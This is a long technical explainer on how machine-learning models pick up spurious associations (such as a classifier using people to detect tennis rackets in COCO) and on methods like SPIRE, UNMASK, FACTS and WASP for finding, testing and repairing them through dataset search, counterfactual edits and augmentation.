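# Finding and removing spurious associations learned by a model, through dataset search and augmentation

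## What it means for a model to learn a spurious association

A spurious association is a statistical link between an input feature and the correct label that holds in the training data but does not define the task. A model that learns such a link often gives right answers for a poor reason, so it does well on data that resembles its training data and badly where the link is weaker or absent. Researchers also call this a shortcut, or a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture.

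Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) give a standard example in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*. They trained ResNet18, a small image network by present standards, to report which objects appear in photographs from COCO, a public dataset that marks each object's outline. The classifier finds the tennis racket in 86.6% of photographs that show a racket and a person, but in only 41.2% of those that show a racket and no person. It also reports rackets that are not there, but only in photographs with people.

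An object can be a racket without anyone holding it, but in COCO, 99% of the photographs with a racket also contain a person, compared with 54% of all photographs. Plumb and colleagues call the object the model should detect Main and the object it may be using as a cue Spurious, even before anyone has confirmed that the model uses it. Sorting the photographs by which of the two objects they contain gives four splits.

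| Split | What the photograph contains | Approximate share of COCO | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | racket and person | 3% | 86.6% |
| Just Main | racket, no person | 0.03% | 41.2% |
| Just Spurious | person, no racket | 51% | 99.5% |
| Neither | no racket, no person | 46% | 100% |

The shares follow by arithmetic from rounded figures, so they are rough, and the one for Just Main especially so.

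### Why ordinary training leads there

Ordinary training adjusts a model until its average loss over the training examples is as low as possible, where the loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation. With the data in four splits, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = \sum_{g} P(g)\,L_g$$

where $P(g)$ is the share of photographs in split $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss on that split. Just Main enters this sum with a weight of about 0.0003. A model could miss every racket in it and the total would hardly move.

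A person in the photograph, meanwhile, is decent evidence of a racket. On the same rounded figures, about one in 18 photographs with a person contains a racket, compared with fewer than one in a thousand without. If the racket is blurred or half out of the frame, leaning towards "racket" when a person is nearby will lower the average loss. The loss doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes this to how loosely people specify the task. In its running example, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds using images and labels, without being told what makes a bird a waterbird. The task therefore allows a rule about the water in the background as much as a rule about the feet.

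This explains why a model would use the person, but not fully why it fails to learn rackets properly as well, since a racket is better evidence of a racket than a person is. The usual answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn easy features first. According to *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a simple feature with a strong link to the label tends to dominate early in training, which delays learning of the features that matter, and the model retains traces of it even after learning them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that models rely more on the wrong feature when the right one is noisier, and that very large models may memorise the training examples that break the association. It is hard to say which of these accounts for the racket. Memorising would at least be easy there, because few photographs show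 a racket on its own.

### Why the usual test does not reveal it

Measuring accuracy on held-back data, the usual safeguard, does not help here because the held-back photographs come from the same source and have the same proportions. If 99% of the rackets in the test set appear with a person, the classifier finds 0.99 × 86.6% + 0.01 × 41.2%, or about 86.1%, of them. That is only half a percentage point below its score on Both, so it would not raise suspicion. If half of the rackets appeared without people, the same classifier would find about 64%. Such a change between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Overall accuracy is even less informative than the share of rackets found. It is above 99% on COCO's proportions, mostly because most photographs contain no racket.

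Relevant photographs are also scarce. Ten thousand test photographs in COCO's proportions would include about three with a racket and no person. Where a split was too small, Plumb and colleagues added photographs from Google Images until it had at least 30. A percentage based on 30 photographs has a standard error of around nine percentage points, so the decimal in "41.2%" means little, but a gap of 45 points is far too large to be due to sampling error.

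Other authors make the same complaint about evaluation. In *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (January 2026), Pathak, Gupta and Jain count test splits with the same biases as the training data among the causes of the problem. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake news collection, recommends simple probes, such as a model given only the metadata. If such a model scores well, the benchmark deserves scrutiny. Test data from another source helps but may not expose the problem. Ye and colleagues cite work on clinical models that relied on spurious features and could still look accurate on external test sets, presumably because the same features appear there too.

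Spurious associations affect models in many fields. Ye and colleagues group the benchmark datasets for the problem under vision, text, graphs, multimodal data and health, and they also discuss it in robots and in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Networks that look for pneumonia have relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals. A robot-control model moved toward a drawer when given an unrelated instruction, because it had seen the drawer so often in training. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model that predicted the quality of sheet-metal parts from production speed when it should have used the forces applied. Pathak and colleagues list emojis in sentiment analysis and the microphone's frequency response in speech recognition. The example most like the racket is in audio. *Uncovering shortcut learning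 in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) looks for classifiers that predict one sound event from another that tends to occur with it. Many of the textbook cases are years old and involve small classifiers, but people were still reporting new cases in September 2026.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The claim that a model has learned a spurious association combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the association is in the data, that the model uses it, and that it is spurious.

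A model often does not rely on a spurious association that is present in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly small language models from 2019 or before, trained on the MNLI dataset. Each MNLI example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis have an odds ratio of 10.01 for contradiction, meaning that the odds of that label are about ten times as high with those words as without them. Neither model passed the test for relying on this feature. BERT did use three other features linked to contradiction, which RoBERTa ignored even though it was trained on the same data. Counting how often features and labels occur together in a dataset therefore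 cannot establish whether a particular model relies on those features.

Image models also do not always learn to rely on a correlation in their training data. Plumb and colleagues took 13 pairs of objects, each made up of a main object for the model to recognise and a spurious one, and built training sets in which they controlled how often the two appeared together. At the strongest setting, 97.5% of the images with the spurious object also contained the main one. For five of the 13 pairs, the models lost little or no accuracy when tested on data without this correlation, so they had evidently learned to recognise the main object itself.

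A model can also rely on a feature that has no association with the label in the dataset, and dataset statistics alone won't reveal this. People appear in 54% of all COCO photographs and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, so the presence of a person gives no information about whether there is a toothbrush. Yet hiding the person changed the classifier's prediction about the toothbrush at least 40% of the time. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found a similar problem in anomaly detection, the task of flagging unusual inputs without labelled examples. It traced reliance on the wrong features less to the data than to the structure of the models, which left them unable to pick out the relevant features however much data they had.

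Even when a model does use an association, no experiment on the model can determine whether the association is spurious, because that depends on the model's purpose. Take a classifier that sorts photographs of birds by their backgrounds. If its purpose is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, the background is a spurious feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if its purpose is to sort the photographs by habitat, the background is the correct feature to use and the bird is the distraction. Because the model and its behaviour are the same in both cases, Plumb and colleagues leave it to a person to label each pattern as spurious or valid.

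A strong association between a feature and the label can even be a sign that the feature belongs to the task. Ravuru and Srivastava found words in two sentiment datasets with average odds ratios of about 5, and these words correlate with the label because the label records sentiment. A procedure that deleted every strong association would also delete the ones the task depends on.

Under a workable definition, an association is spurious if it does not define the task and is not expected to hold outside the training data, though definitions differ. The association between rackets and people is spurious in this sense, because people are not part of what defines a racket, and a photograph of a shop display could show rackets without people.

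*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes associations that exist in the world from those that come from how the data was sampled. If a photographer's signature appears on all of the waterbird pictures and none of the others, that is an accident of collection and will vanish in the next dataset. But waterbirds really are found on water more often than landbirds are, so that link will hold elsewhere on average, though not for every bird and not necessarily with the same strength. How much this matters depends on where the model will be used. Plumb and colleagues allow that repair may not be worth the trouble for someone who is certain that the distribution will not shift, but such certainty is probably rare.

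### The order of work

These distinctions suggest searching for candidate associations, testing whether the model uses them, judging which are spurious, repairing the training data, and checking the result, in that order.

Searching a dataset means looking for features that tend to accompany a label. If the dataset consists of photographs with labelled objects, the candidates are pairs of objects, but for text, a person or an automated method must first propose the features.

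Testing usually relies on counterfactual examples, which are copies of an input edited to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. For example, covering the person in a photograph from Both turns it into a Just Main photograph. If this changes the classifier's prediction about the racket, as it does 63% of the time, the person was contributing to the prediction.

Post hoc explanations, which try to explain a trained model's output, are an alternative to both searching and testing. The best known kind is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that appear to matter most to the output. Researchers disagree about how well saliency maps find spurious associations.

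The published pipelines do not all follow the sequence exactly. Plumb and colleagues combine searching and testing. Their method, SPIRE, takes every pair of objects that occurs together often enough, about 2,700 pairs in COCO, hides the second object, and ranks the pairs by how often the prediction changes, which is how they found the toothbrush example. Ravuru and Srivastava search the dataset first and edit texts only for the features that survive. This saves a lot of editing, but a feature with no association to any label is never tested. Their pipeline also has no human judge. They instruct a language model to propose patterns that the task does not logically require, then use statistical filters and the test of reliance to select among them.

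Both pipelines repair the model by working on its data. Augmentation adds edited or generated examples to the training data, such as photographs with the person or the racket removed, so that the person stops being a useful clue. Ravuru and Srivastava mostly regroup and reweight existing examples, with the same aim.

Checking a repair then means measuring accuracy on each split separately, before and after the repair. Plumb and colleagues use only unedited photographs for this, because their edits leave grey boxes behind. A model trained on edited photographs could learn to respond to the boxes, and it would then score well on an edited test set while still missing rackets that lie on the ground.

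## Searching a dataset for candidate associations

A search needs a list of features that might accompany a label, and a record of which training examples have each one. Finding associations is then mostly counting. The list is the harder part, because a feature missing from it will never turn up in the counts. Where the list comes from depends on what the dataset includes. COCO includes object outlines, but most text collections and many image collections include only labels.

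### Images with labelled objects

SPIRE builds its candidate pairs from COCO's own object types. Plumb and colleagues test every ordered pair of types that appear together in at least 25 training images, which gives roughly 2,700 pairs. The order matters because a classifier could use people to find ties without doing the reverse.

The threshold is there because the test needs images from Both to edit. Twenty-five images is a small sample. If the prediction changes for 40% of them, the standard error is about ten percentage points.

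Nothing in this selection depends on how strongly the two objects are associated. Plumb and colleagues do calculate the strength for some pairs, as a quantity they call bias:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{P(\text{Spurious} \mid \text{Main}) - P(\text{Spurious})}{P(\text{Spurious})}$$

Forks and dining tables have a bias of 6.56, because tables appear in 10% of all photographs and in 76% of those with a fork. Rackets and people have a bias of only 0.83, even though 99% of photographs with a racket also include a person. People are so common in COCO that no object's bias with them can exceed about 0.85. The odds ratio ranks the two pairs the other way round. On the same rounded figures, it is about 90 for rackets and people and about 37 for forks and tables. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which pairs rank highest in a search by strength.

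Filtering by strength of association would also have removed the unassociated pairs that the classifier relies on, such as toothbrushes and people, or birds and sheep (bias 0.00). Keeping every pair with enough images avoids this.

The threshold tends to remove negative associations, where one object is a sign that the other is absent, because two objects that rarely appear together have few images in Both. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Some negative pairs still pass the threshold, such as ties and cats. A cat appears in 4% of all photographs but in only 1% of those with a tie.

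The bigger restriction is that the list contains only the objects that COCO's annotators outlined, so it has no entry for lighting, colour or camera angle. People can sometimes add annotations with little work. For a set of skin-lesion photographs, some of which show a brightly coloured sticker, Plumb and colleagues cut each image into segments, grouped the segments into nine clusters by average colour, and looked at samples to decide which clusters were stickers. This found 86.7% of the stickers, and 99% of what it marked was a sticker. But they already knew that stickers were the problem, and this procedure would not have suggested them as a candidate.

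### Text, with a language model to write the list

Text has no outlines to start from, and a sentence could have any number of features. In UNMASK, a language model lists the candidate features. Ravuru and Srivastava draw 5,000 training examples, balanced across the labels, and show them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in batches of 40 with the labels removed. For each batch, they ask for up to five superficial features that recur in the examples and that the task does not logically require. Without the labels, GPT-4o can't just describe what the examples labeled as contradictions have in common, so it proposes features that might matter. The statistical analysis comes afterward.

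For each feature, GPT-4o also writes a predicate, a short line of Python that returns true or false for any text. One predicate is true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Another is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negative words, such as "never" and "mustn't". Counting the texts that match a predicate takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested the alternative of asking a language model whether each text has the feature. The best of the three models they tried, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the code in 93.9% of cases overall, but in only 84.8% where a feature combined conditions or involved a negation.

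Most of the proposals are discarded. The table gives the numbers for MNLI and for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity.

| Stage | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the language model | 625 | 1,695 |
| Left after removing duplicate descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| Left after checking and repairing the code | 301 | 418 |
| Left after merging predicates that pick out much the same texts | 172 | 223 |
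| Selected after the statistical tests | 10 | 10 |

The first cull removes exact copies, then descriptions with nearly the same meaning, judged by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. To repair the predicates, the pipeline runs each one on the batch it came from, and Qwen3-32B checks the output to decide whether the code matches its description. If it doesn't, GPT-4o uses the feedback to rewrite the code, for up to two rounds. The pipeline discards any predicate that still isn't valid Python. The second cull merges two predicates only if their wording is similar and they are true of largely the same texts, so it keeps both features when their names are similar but their behaviour differs.

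The repair step lets some mistakes through. One predicate for IMDB, a set of film reviews, is meant to match reviews that contain "favorite" and a negation. But its negation check passes if the letters "no" appear anywhere in the review, even inside "know" or "another", as they do in almost any long review. In effect, the predicate matches reviews that contain "favorite", which explains why a feature with "negation" in its name is associated with positive reviews, at an odds ratio of 5.67. Anyone can find this kind of error by reading one line of code, which isn't possible when a feature exists only as a cluster or a direction inside a network.

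### From a table of counts to an odds ratio

The statistical part begins with a two-by-two table for each combination of a predicate and a label. For example, the predicate might be that the hypothesis contains negative words, and the label might be "contradiction". Ravuru and Srivastava publish the ratios for this example without the counts, but the counts below reproduce those ratios for a set of 1,500 sentence pairs with 500 of each label.

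| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Negative word in the hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
| No negative word | 342 | 861 |

Among pairs with a negative word, the odds of a contradiction are 158 to 139, or 1.14. Among the rest they are 342 to 861, or 0.40. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{158 / 139}{342 / 861} = \frac{158 \times 861}{139 \times 342} \approx 2.86$$

The same table also gives the feature's coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of contradictions that have the feature, here 158 of 500, or 31.6%. Precision is the share of pairs with the feature that are contradictions, here 158 of 297, or 53%.

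An odds ratio above 1 could be luck. Fisher's exact test asks how likely such a table would be if the feature and the label had nothing to do with each other. It keeps the row and column totals fixed, in which case the chance that exactly $a$ of the 297 pairs with a negative word are contradictions is

$$P(a) = \frac{\binom{500}{a}\binom{1000}{297-a}}{\binom{1500}{297}}$$

The p-value is the sum of this probability over every outcome at least as improbable as the observed one. A third of all pairs are contradictions, so we would expect about 99 of the 297 to be contradictions, with a standard deviation of about 7. The actual count of 158 is about eight standard deviations higher, too far to plausibly be luck.

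Odds ratios are less reliable for rare features. The highest odds ratio on MNLI is 10.01, for "always" or "every" against "never" or "no". This feature has 1% coverage and 83% precision, which in a set of this size means about six pairs, five of them contradictions. If an annotator had labelled one of those five differently, the odds ratio would drop to about 4. The feature still came first in the pipeline's final ranking, although neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it.

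### Running hundreds of tests at once

A result is usually called significant if its p-value is below 0.05, a threshold that an unrelated feature and label would pass about one time in 20. That rate is tolerable for one test, but MNLI's 172 predicates and three labels make 516 tests, so about 26 combinations would pass even if every predicate were irrelevant. Testing 2,700 pairs of objects would likewise produce about 135 false positives.

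The crude remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here each p-value would have to be below 0.0001, which would throw out many real associations with the false ones. Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

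and accepts the $k$ smallest. With 516 tests and $\alpha = 0.05$, the fortieth p-value in the list has to be below about 0.0039. Bonferroni controls the chance of even one false alarm, whereas this procedure controls the share of false alarms among the accepted results, at 5% on average. In Ravuru and Srivastava's configuration the largest p-value to pass was 0.00399, about twelve times stricter than 0.05. Strictly speaking, the guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain harmless ways, and tests of one predicate against three mutually exclusive labels do not quite fit.

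A second safeguard reduces that worry. Before any testing, the pipeline sets aside 30% of the 5,000 examples. A combination that is significant on the other 70%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and at least five examples, must be significant again on the held-out examples, with an odds ratio still at least 1.5. The retest also gives a fairer estimate of an association's strength, because the largest of the 516 odds ratios tend to be inflated by chance, and that inflation doesn't carry over to new examples. But the held-out examples come from the same collection, so the retest can't show whether an association holds elsewhere.

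SPIRE uses no significance tests, and it has less need of them. Across the COCO pairs, hiding the second object changes the prediction 10% of the time on average. A pair with a true rate of 10% would reach 40% on 25 images less than once in ten thousand tries, so very few of the 2,700 pairs should get there by chance. A pair with a true rate of 20 or 30% could do so more easily.

After the retest, UNMASK applies two more filters. One removes features with a coverage above 90%, on the theory that a feature present in nearly every example of a label is probably part of the label's definition. The other removes features with a precision below 35%, as too weak to predict anything. Neither cut-off is very convincing. When two labels are equally common, any feature with an odds ratio above 1 has a precision above 50%, so the precision filter removes no such feature. The coverage filter nearly removed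 an important feature, whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. Its coverage for entailment was 88.5%, and removing it later shifted the models' predictions more than removing any other feature in the MNLI list.

The pipeline scores the remaining features, giving equal weight to the logarithm of the odds ratio, coverage and precision. It then groups features that tend to occur together, keeps the best of each group, and takes the ten with the highest scores. On MNLI, these ten features are of only three kinds. Three measure word overlap, six look for negative or absolute words in various arrangements, and one compares lengths.

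Researchers had documented the overlap and negation associations in MNLI by 2019, so the dataset is useful for checking that the pipeline works but poorly suited to showing whether it would discover something new. GPT-4o's training data may well have included descriptions of these associations, and withholding the labels doesn't rule that out. The same concern applies to the rerun with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. The rerun took about 32 minutes, cost about three dollars, and proposed nine of the original ten features, but its final ten left out two of the features that combine both sentences.

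### What the choice of vocabulary costs

CivilComments allows a direct comparison of two vocabularies. The simplest kind of search over text uses single words. For each word $w$ and label $y$ it computes the pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{P(w, y)}{P(w)\,P(y)} = \log \frac{P(y \mid w)}{P(y)}$$

and keeps the words with the highest values. Annotators have marked many of the comments for mentions of eight identity groups, such as Muslims or Black people, and models trained on this data are prone to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore checked whether each search turned up words for these groups without access to the marks. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the eight groups. UNMASK's ten predicates covered six, missing only male and female.

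The formula explains much of the failure. Since $P(y)$ is the same for every word, ranking by PMI in this plain form is the same as ranking by precision, and it ignores how many comments contain the word. Insults rank high because they are rare outside toxic comments. "Muslim" ranks below them because it appears in plenty of harmless comments, though a model can still learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

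The comparison is a little unfair to the PMI search, because its list had only ten single words, whereas one predicate can hold a whole list of religions. A longer list might have reached some of the groups. But even a longer list of single words could not express a ratio of two lengths, or a clash between a word in the premise and a word in the hypothesis. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the features to repair a model, UNMASK's list did better than the single words under one repair method and worse under another.

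According to Ravuru and Srivastava, predicates, which are short tests on the characters of a text, cannot define topic, style or features that depend on meaning. A search that finds nothing may therefore have missed associations that predicates cannot express. For example, none of 95 candidates survived in one dataset where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, but the dataset may still have contained associations of this kind.

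### Searching without annotations

If the images have no annotations describing their contents, the trained network can be used to find candidate features. Networks turn each input into a list of numbers before classifying it, and features that help predict the labels affect those numbers. Several methods search the numbers for signs of such features. Most of the published results are from 2022 to 2024 and cover image classifiers.

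*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) starts from images with only class labels. It looks for slices, groups of images within a class, where an association breaks down, such as birds on water in a dataset where most birds stand on grass. Searching a model's mistakes can miss these images, because a network that has memorised them classifies them correctly. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary network's training accuracy differed by only a tenth of a percentage point between images that fitted the association and images that broke it.

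So they first make the network worse on purpose. They train it to minimise

$$\text{average loss} + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights and $\lambda$ is unusually large. The second term penalises large weights, so the network can afford only a simple rule, and the simple rule tends to be the grass. They try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that splits each class most sharply into images the network is sure of and images it gets confidently wrong. With this network the gap in training accuracy grew to 23 points.

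The second stage sorts the images of each class into 36 clusters, grouping images that have similar outputs from the weakened network and similar CLIP embeddings. CLIP is an OpenAI model that places images and texts in a common space so that matching ones lie close together. A person then looks at ten images from each of the clusters with the lowest accuracy. For birds, the first two clusters showed birds on water (21% accuracy) and birds at sunset (22%), while a cluster of birds on grass had 100% accuracy.

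The main test of FACTS used photographs of six classes in six settings, with each class appearing in one particular setting 95% of the time. That leaves 30 unusual combinations to find. For each combination, Yenamandra and colleagues took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of its top ten images belonged to that combination. The average was 62%, compared with 27% and 19% for two earlier methods that work from an ordinary model's errors. On two easier datasets, FACTS only matched the better of those methods. The measure is generous because FACTS can propose 36 clusters per class and only the best match counts, but the researchers separately found that sorting clusters by accuracy does put the useful ones near the top.

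FACTS can find a spurious association only if some images in the dataset break it. If every bird stood on grass, there would be no slice to find. FACTS also assumes that each image has at most one spurious feature, which a photograph of a person on grass at sunset could easily violate. Finally, its clusters show which associations a deliberately simple network would learn, and the model in use may have learned different ones.

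*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) examines individual units in a network's last layer before the output. It again starts with a set of labelled images, and it uses a network that has undergone adversarial training, which means training on images with small changes designed to fool it. Units in such a network tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each class, the method picks the five units that contribute most to the class's score. People then look at the five images that activate each unit most, with heatmaps of the regions responsible, and decide whether the unit responds to the class itself or to something that accompanies it. For example, one unit responds to flowers, which is valid for the class "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

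With those judgements in place, the method can rank every image in a class. Its spuriosity is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the set of units marked as spurious for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is how strongly image $x$ activates unit $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. Otters in rippling water come out at the top of their class and otters on land at the bottom. The bottom of the ranking thus supplies the exceptions that a later test or repair needs.

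On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, people judged 5,000 class-unit pairs and marked 630 as spurious, across 357 classes. The method can also find features that nobody deliberately added. Researchers use CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, to study hair-colour classifiers that rely on gender. Wang and colleagues found units that responded to faces instead of hair, and the images at the two ends of the ranking differed in skin colour, which suggests a second association, with race.

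The 643 classes with no spurious unit may still have spurious cues, because the search covers only five units per class and will miss a cue that is spread over many units or sits in the sixth. It may also miss cues because it relies on an adversarially trained network, whose units are easier to interpret. When Wang and colleagues compared 89 models, the adversarially trained ones depended least on spurious features, so such a network is the kind most likely to have ignored some of the cues that other networks use. The search also requires human labour, although they describe ways to automate the judging. For a new dataset, they need only train a final layer on top of an existing network, which takes minutes.

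Rankings and slices both depend on examples that break the association. *WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) is meant to work without such examples, using the classifier's weights instead. It needs a model like CLIP, which represents texts and images as comparable vectors. The classifier on top of that model has one weight vector per class, which starts as CLIP's vector for the class name. Training then moves these vectors. If firefighters appear in many photographs of fire trucks, moving the "fire truck" vector towards the "firefighter" vector lowers the loss, even if no photograph shows one without the other.

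To find out what the vectors have moved towards, Păduraru and colleagues need words to compare them with. A captioning model describes the training images, a keyword extractor pulls phrases from the captions, and a language model together with a dictionary removes the phrases that refer to the classes themselves. Each remaining concept $c$ gets a score for class $k$,

$$s_k(c) = w_k^{\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top} M(c)$$

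where $w_k$ is the trained weight vector and $M(c)$ is the model's vector for the concept. The score is high if the concept lies close to this class and far from at least one other. The method sorts the concepts by score and cuts the list where the curve bends most sharply.

On ImageNet this pointed to firefighters as a cue for "fire truck", and the classifier did give that label to a photograph with a peafowl in the foreground and no fire truck. A more systematic check added the discovered concepts to the descriptions that CLIP compares with an image when it classifies without further training, for example by adding a background to the name of a bird. On Waterbirds, the benchmark of water and land birds, this raised worst-group accuracy (the accuracy for whichever combination of label and feature the model handles worst) from 35.2% to 50.3%. Concepts from the best earlier methods reached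 48.1%, so most of the gain does not depend on reading weights. On CelebA the change was negligible, from 72.8% to 73.1%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose by 20 points while average accuracy fell by nine.

WASP can find only concepts that appear in the captions. A captioning model will produce "firefighter" but is unlikely to produce "scanned at a lower resolution". The score also uses only the trained vectors and doesn't subtract their initial values. If CLIP already placed "firefighter" near "fire truck", the concept could score high even if the new data contributed nothing, so a high score alone doesn't prove that the model learned the association from the dataset.

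Hosseini and colleagues proposed SpurLens in 2025 for multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. Ravuru and Srivastava describe it as comparing a model's accuracy on images where a cue is naturally present with its accuracy on images where the cue is absent. This avoids the artifacts that editing images leaves behind. But the two groups of photographs usually differ in other ways too, and as Plumb and colleagues observe of such comparisons in general, any of those differences could cause a drop in accuracy. For example, rackets photographed without people may also be smaller or in the shade, and the comparison would count the effects of size and shade as effects of the missing person.

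## Testing whether the model uses a candidate

Editing a photograph avoids that problem. If someone hides the person and changes nothing else, the racket's size and lighting stay the same, so any change in the classifier's prediction must be due to the edit. Both pipelines use counterfactual examples like this to test reliance. The main worry is that an edit rarely changes only one thing.

### Hiding an object in a photograph

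SPIRE takes the photographs in Both, hides Spurious in each one, and counts how often the classifier changes its answer about Main. Call the result the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{|\text{Both}|}\sum_{x \in \text{Both}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{-S})\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's yes-or-no prediction for Main, $x^{-S}$ is the photograph with Spurious hidden, and the bracket equals 1 when $f(x)$ and $f(x^{-S})$ differ. With rackets as Main and people as Spurious, the flip rate is 63%.

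Plumb and colleagues hide an object by filling the rectangle around it with plain grey, without covering Main. Across all of the roughly 2,700 pairs in COCO, 29 had a flip rate of at least 40%. The mean was 10.0% and the median 7.7%, so hiding the second object usually made little difference. The 29 include some obvious pairs, such as ties and people, and some less obvious ones, such as dogs and sheep.

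A change in the prediction in either direction counts as evidence that the model uses a candidate, so the search can find negative associations as well as positive ones. In the positive case, hiding a person makes the classifier stop detecting the racket. In the negative case, a cat is a sign that there is no tie, so the classifier should tend to miss the tie while the cat is visible and detect it once the cat is hidden.

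An earlier removal test could not have found that pair. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) edited each COCO photograph to make one copy without the object itself and others that each lacked one of its companions. A sound classifier should score the object higher in the copies that still contain it than in the copy that doesn't. The classifier tested failed to do so in 34% of cases when the comparison used the lowest score among the copies containing the object, and in 24% when it used their average. Only a companion whose removal lowers the object's score can cause such a failure, so the test misses a cat whose presence lowers the score for a tie.

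The test also works for labels that aren't objects. Plumb and colleagues trained a classifier to tell photographs captioned "runway" from those captioned "street". Hiding the airplanes changed its prediction for 50.7% of the runway photographs.

The flip rate records only whether the answer changes between yes and no, so it misses a drop in confidence from 99% to 55% but counts a drop from 51% to 49%. Because every photograph in the test contains Main, the flip rate also provides little information about cases where the classifier detects a racket that isn't there. Testing for those requires other edits, such as hiding the racket and leaving the person. Plumb and colleagues use such edits as a sanity check on repaired models, but not in the search.

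### How precise a flip rate is

For rackets and people, Both contains thousands of photographs, so the 63% is precise. A pair can enter the search with only 25. If 16 of those 25 answers change, the flip rate is 64%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, is wide:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

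With $\hat p = 0.64$, $n = 25$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 80%. A pair that barely qualifies, with 10 changes out of 25, has an interval from 23% to 59%.

Picking the highest rates out of 2,700 adds an upward bias to this noise, because a pair is more likely to make the list if its measured rate is above its true rate by chance. A pair with 25 photographs and a true rate of 20% would reach 40% about 1.7% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would do so about 19% of the time. If 200 pairs were like the first, three or four would be on the list. So a few of the 29 may have true rates well below 40%, though probably still above the average for COCO. Choosing the pairs with half of the photographs and measuring the flip rate on the other half would remove the bias, but the samples would be even smaller.

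Small samples are a particular problem for negative associations, such as the one between ties and cats. About 3% of COCO's photographs contain a tie, and 1% of those also contain a cat, so a training set of around 100,000 photographs has about 30 in Both. The tie and cat result is therefore good evidence that the search can find negative associations, but it doesn't reliably measure how strong this one is.

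One way around this is to start from Just Main, which is plentiful for such pairs, and add the other object. Someone could paste cats into photographs with ties and count how many ties the classifier then misses, though a pasted cat may look as unnatural as a grey box. Plumb and colleagues suggest varying the starting group and the edit in this way, and they already paste objects into photographs for other purposes. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) applies the same logic to multimodal language models by adding new content to an image and comparing the model's output before and after.

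### Whether the grey boxes cause the changes

COCO's photographs don't contain large grey rectangles, so a classifier may change its answer because of the box and not because the person is gone. There is good evidence that similar networks do this. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded when a ResNet-50, a larger relative of SPIRE's ResNet18, changed its answer. The answer changed quickly even when they blacked out the least important squares first. With half of the image gone, the answers were concentrated in unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because the black squares looked like those things.

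Plumb and colleagues reply that if grey boxes were enough to change the classifier's answer, hiding almost any object would change it, yet on average the answer changes less than 10% of the time. This answers the general objection fairly well. The test by Jain and colleagues was also harsher, since they scattered squares across the image and used a model that picks one class out of 1,000, where a small disturbance can change which class scores highest. SPIRE adds only one or a few boxes, and its classifier answers a yes-or-no question.

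The average is weaker evidence about particular pairs. A person usually fills more of a photograph than a toothbrush or a fork does, and hiding a larger area tends to do more damage. For people and rackets, the result should be compared with the effect of a grey box of the same size placed elsewhere in the same photographs. If that box changed the answer 15% of the time, only the remaining 48 points would be due to hiding the person. Shetty and colleagues instead limited the effect of size by never removing an object that filled 30% or more of the image.

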